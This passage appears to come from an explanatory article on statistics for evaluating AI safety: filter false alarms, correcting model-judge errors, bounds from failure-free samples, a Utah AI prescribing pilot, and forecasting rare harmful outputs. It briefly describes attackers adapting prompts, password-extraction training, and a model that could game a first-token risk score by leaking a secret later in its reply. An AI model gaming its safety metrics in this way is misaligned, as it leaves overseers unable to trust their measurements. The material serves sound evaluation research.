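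Developers can reduce the burden of a strict filter on users in two ways. One is a fallback, which gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. If that is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the strict setting in the earlier table becomes the best choice once a miss is as bad as 1,125 refusals, instead of 11,250. Developers can also give verified users a looser filter, as Anthropic does for life scientists, because the base rate of harm should be lower among them. However, a profession alone is weak evidence of good intentions, as the scientists Anthropic blocked illustrate.

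An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between topics. If a tenth of harmless replies concern biology and the filter flags 4.1% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.5%. A student asking about biology would then have harmless replies blocked 41 times as often as a student asking about history.

Harmless text may also resemble harmful text because of who wrote it. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a filter flagged a harmless statement that someone had made about themselves. In another, a model let through a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Two examples can't show how often such errors affect any group, so an operator has to measure false alarms separately for each group.

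Miss rates also vary by subject. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the moderation system omni-moderation detected 90% of harmful outputs about cybersecurity but only 46% of those involving privacy, with 100 examples of each.

### Reviewing a flagged case

A flag from the first filter has a 1.9% chance of being right, which may justify withholding a reply but not suspending an account. Repeated flags don't prove bad intent. Someone who receives 1,000 harmless replies should expect five flags at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and more if they work in a subject where the filter more often flags harmless replies.

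A human reviewer can look at evidence that the filter didn't use, such as the account's history or the user's explanation. OpenAI says that blocking a reply for suspicious biology activity also triggers automated review, with human review when needed, and that misuse can lead to suspension. At four minutes a case, reviewing the first filter's 5,095 flags would take 340 hours, while reviewing the 140 left after an independent second check would take about nine. Even with the second check, a service with 100 million replies a day would need over 900 hours of review daily, so developers have to reserve human review for the most serious cases.

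An appeal lets the user supply missing context, such as proof that a request came from a hospital laboratory. Users can appeal only if they know about the block. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against some AI development work, and Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A successful appeal can restore access and give the developer a corrected label for retraining, but it often comes too late for the original task.

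Appeals can identify only wrongful blocks, because users who wanted a harmful reply and received it have no reason to appeal. To find the harmful replies that the filter missed, the operator also has to check a random sample of the replies it let through.

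## Estimating a failure rate from individual judgments

An operator can estimate how often a model fails by checking a random sample of its replies. If people read 1,000 replies and find 20 harmful ones, the estimated rate of harmful replies is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. This conversion has a stronger statistical basis than any other between individual judgments and population-level metrics, because a failure rate is an average of individual verdicts. Estimation is harder when a model judge gives the verdicts, because its mistakes affect the average, and when failures are so rare that the sample contains none.

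### Subtracting the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 800 of 10,000 outputs as bad. The raw failure rate is 8%, but it includes false alarms and leaves out the bad outputs that the judge missed. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge should flag a share

$$p = 0.90\,\theta + 0.05\,(1-\theta)$$

Setting $p$ to 0.08 gives $\theta$ = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. With sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the general formula is

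$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, about 353 outputs are bad. The judge flags 318 of them along with 482 good ones. Most of its flags are therefore wrong, but the correction still works because it uses only the totals.

The raw rate can also be too low. With this judge, it overstates true failure rates below one third and understates those above. If half the outputs were bad, the judge would flag only 47.5% of all outputs.

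### How the interval widens

The figure of 3.5% treats the judge's sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate them from outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It rests on the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

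where $n$ is the number of outputs the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people have labelled. The table applies it to the example, leaving out some small-sample adjustments.

| Labelled outputs | Outputs judged | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 10,000 | 2.9% to 4.2% |
| 200 good, 100 bad | 10,000 | 0.0% to 7.0% |
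| 200 good, 100 bad | Unlimited | 0.1% to 7.0% |
| 2,000 good, 100 bad | 10,000 | 2.3% to 4.8% |

With 300 labels, the interval is more than five times as wide as it would be if the error rates were known, and running the judge on more outputs barely helps. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. The 8% flag rate implies a failure rate of 1.2% if the specificity is 0.93 and 5.7% if it is 0.97. When failures are rare, most of the labels should therefore go to good outputs. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would label about eight good outputs for each bad one here, narrowing the interval from ±3.5 points to ±3.1.

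People could instead label 300 random outputs and ignore the judge. That would give an interval of about ±2.1 points, narrower than either.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs beats them only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, even with unlimited outputs to grade. A judge less than about 85% accurate never beats them. They measured the accuracy of seven judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

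### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with many machine predictions, and make no assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is the judge's average on many outputs plus the average human correction on a few:

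$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human verdict, where 1 means a bad output and 0 a good one. The second sum covers the $n$ outputs that have both verdicts.

Say the judge flags 8% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 500 drawn at random from the same stream. They find 18 bad outputs (3.6%), while the judge flags 42 of the same 500 (8.4%). The average correction is 3.6 − 8.4 = −4.8 points, so the estimated failure rate is 8 − 4.8 = 3.2%.

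This estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the judge flags 16 of the 18 bad outputs and also flags 26 good ones, its verdicts differ from the human labels on 28 outputs, and those differences add more noise than the 18 failures do. The usual remedy is to give the judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every judge verdict by a number $\lambda$. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, and with a well-chosen $\lambda$ it is never less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, the best value is about 0.36.

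| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 3.6% | ±1.6 points |
| Judge's average plus the full correction | 3.2% | ±2.1 points |
| The same with $\lambda$ = 0.36 | 3.5% | ±1.4 points |

The 10,000 machine verdicts make the 500 human labels about as informative as 710.

### Why the saving stops at about half

That gain is close to what anyone can expect from such a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that judge verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

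$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses random samples and right-or-wrong verdicts, however many outputs the judge grades. They also proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. The multiplier is then at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

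Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the 100. The multiplier is highest if the judge flags all ten wrong answers and also flags ten correct ones. Half of its flags are then false, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. If some of the judge's ten errors are wrong answers it missed, the multiplier is lower.

New models are often better than the available judges, and uncorrected verdicts can then be misleading. For example, a judge might grade yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. One model gets the same 80 right plus five more, and another gets the same 80 plus ten more. The judge marks every improvement as a mistake, so it scores the models at 95 and 90 and ranks the better one lower.

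Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On the question-answering benchmark MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two on MMLU, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged.

Dorner and colleagues note that the limit doesn't apply where judging is substantially easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the effective number of labels, rather than double it. Such a judge is hard to get when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, even a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can at most double the effective number of labels.

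### What recent papers disagree about

The main dispute is over which human labels an evaluator can reuse. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the failure rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Prediction-powered inference requires the average gap between human and judge labels to stay the same, and that gap depends on the failure rate.

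For example, if the same judge flagged 22% of some old labelled outputs, of which 20% were bad, the average correction is −2 points. If the judge flags 8% of new outputs, this correction gives a failure rate of 6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 3.5%, which is right if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects to measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for several models. Suppose two models each fail 3.5% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the first model's outputs and 0.97 on the second's, perhaps because the second model's outputs are clearer. An evaluator who used 0.95 for both would estimate the second model's failure rate at 1.3% and conclude that it fails about a third as often as the first.

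Fiedler found a failure of this kind when Mistral Large judged biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying one set of error rates to both models put the less accurate one ahead with high confidence. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference performed better in Fiedler's simulations, where it used separate labels for each model.

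Others disagree about where the calculation should account for the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these errors in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, with an extension that lets them vary across kinds of output. None of these methods removes the need for trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that evaluators can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation using the judge's comparisons alone. Among 15 judges, cheap models strongly preferred long answers and frontier models showed no such preference, so evaluators have to test each judge.

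Lee's and Fiedler's warnings are compatible, since they concern different quantities that may change. Labeling a fresh random sample of outputs from the model under test avoids both problems, and prediction-powered inference is then a good way to use the labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful for tracking one model's changing failure rate over time, with occasional checks that the judge's error rates have not changed. Fiedler recommends reporting those error rates, with confidence intervals, for every model compared.

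### When a sample contains no failures

Neither correction can measure a very rare failure. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.085% of outputs, compared with 5% if none are bad. A tiny error in the estimated specificity would hide the difference. People have to check the outputs instead, and they will often find no failures.

A clean sample still limits the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent checks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

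$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 checks with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. One failure in 500 raises it to about 0.95%. To bring the bound down to one in a million, people would have to check three million outputs without finding a failure. At four minutes each, that would take 200,000 hours.

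### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah launched a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The pilot is one of three new AI pilots in the state, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

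*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. With one prescription per patient and no errors found, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after the first stage and 0.6% after the second. An error rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients.

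Finding no errors in the first stage would be weak evidence of a low error rate, because an AI that gets one prescription in 100 wrong would pass that stage 37% of the time.

The bounds also rest on several assumptions:

- *The physician notices every error.* If the physician catches only 80% of them, the bounds rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%. Someone approving a plausible recommendation may miss more than someone who chooses the treatment independently, and a bad skin reaction may appear only after the review.
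- *Later patients resemble the first 500.* Early users might be younger or healthier than those who join later.
- *The AI stays the same.* If the company corrects it after a mistake, the count should start again from zero.
- *Errors are independent.* A fault that affects only patients with one uncommon condition produces errors that come together or not at all.

Even if all of these hold, the bound applies to the failure rate averaged across all patients. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would be absent from the first 500 about 61% of the time, and the AI could be wrong for everyone who has it while its overall failure rate stays below 0.6%.

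The weekly sample is meant to detect later changes, and a larger sample can detect them sooner. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, the chance of finding at least one error in the first week is 64%. A year of such samples without an error would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate, but only if the rate had been steady.

### Making rare failures more common

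Developers with access to a model's internals can estimate a low failure rate without waiting for failures to occur naturally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered model writes output $x$, $p(x)$ the probability that the original does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ outputs of the altered model is

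$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, each 1,000 times less likely in the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred attempts with the original model would most likely have produced no harmful answers, which would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

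The method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also relies on a model judge to decide which answers are harmful, so the judge's errors remain in the estimate.

The same experiments show that a single attempt can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Wording also mattered: Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

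### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may need to know how the model will respond to the worst of the next 100,000. The 3/n bound covers the average failure rate but doesn't show how dangerous the worst prompt will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extending a trend among the riskiest prompts in the test:

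1. Estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, $p$, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero even if no test answer was harmful.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share $S$ of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
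5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ prompts, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of $S$ falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in prompts:

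| Prompts at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The riskiest prompt in the test would usually not produce the behaviour, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that would produce it about a fifth of the time.

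Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and earlier. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

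The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by an average factor of roughly 3,000 or more. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since most tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half.

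### When the forecast fails

The method assumes that test and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two reasons the method can fail even without such a change. The top scores may not follow a straight line, or the test may contain no prompts of a rare but dangerous kind. If that kind makes up 0.3% of prompts, a 44-prompt test will miss it about 87% of the time, while 900 later prompts will almost always include at least one. The line is then fitted only to milder prompts, and the forecast is too low.

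They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 60.

Angell and colleagues had more success with their own estimates of harm, reliably predicting worst-case risk on prompts left out of the test. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so nearly every left-out prompt was a rewording of a question already in the test. The toxic prompts are a better guide to what happens when users ask new questions.

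Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In one experiment, they instructed small models to keep a password secret and trained them on attempts to extract it. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in their main test. However, training against a risk score can make the score less trustworthy. Their score used only the first token of each reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. They therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. By the 3/n rule, the trained version could still have a leak rate of up to about 0.04% on those prompts, if the replies were independent.
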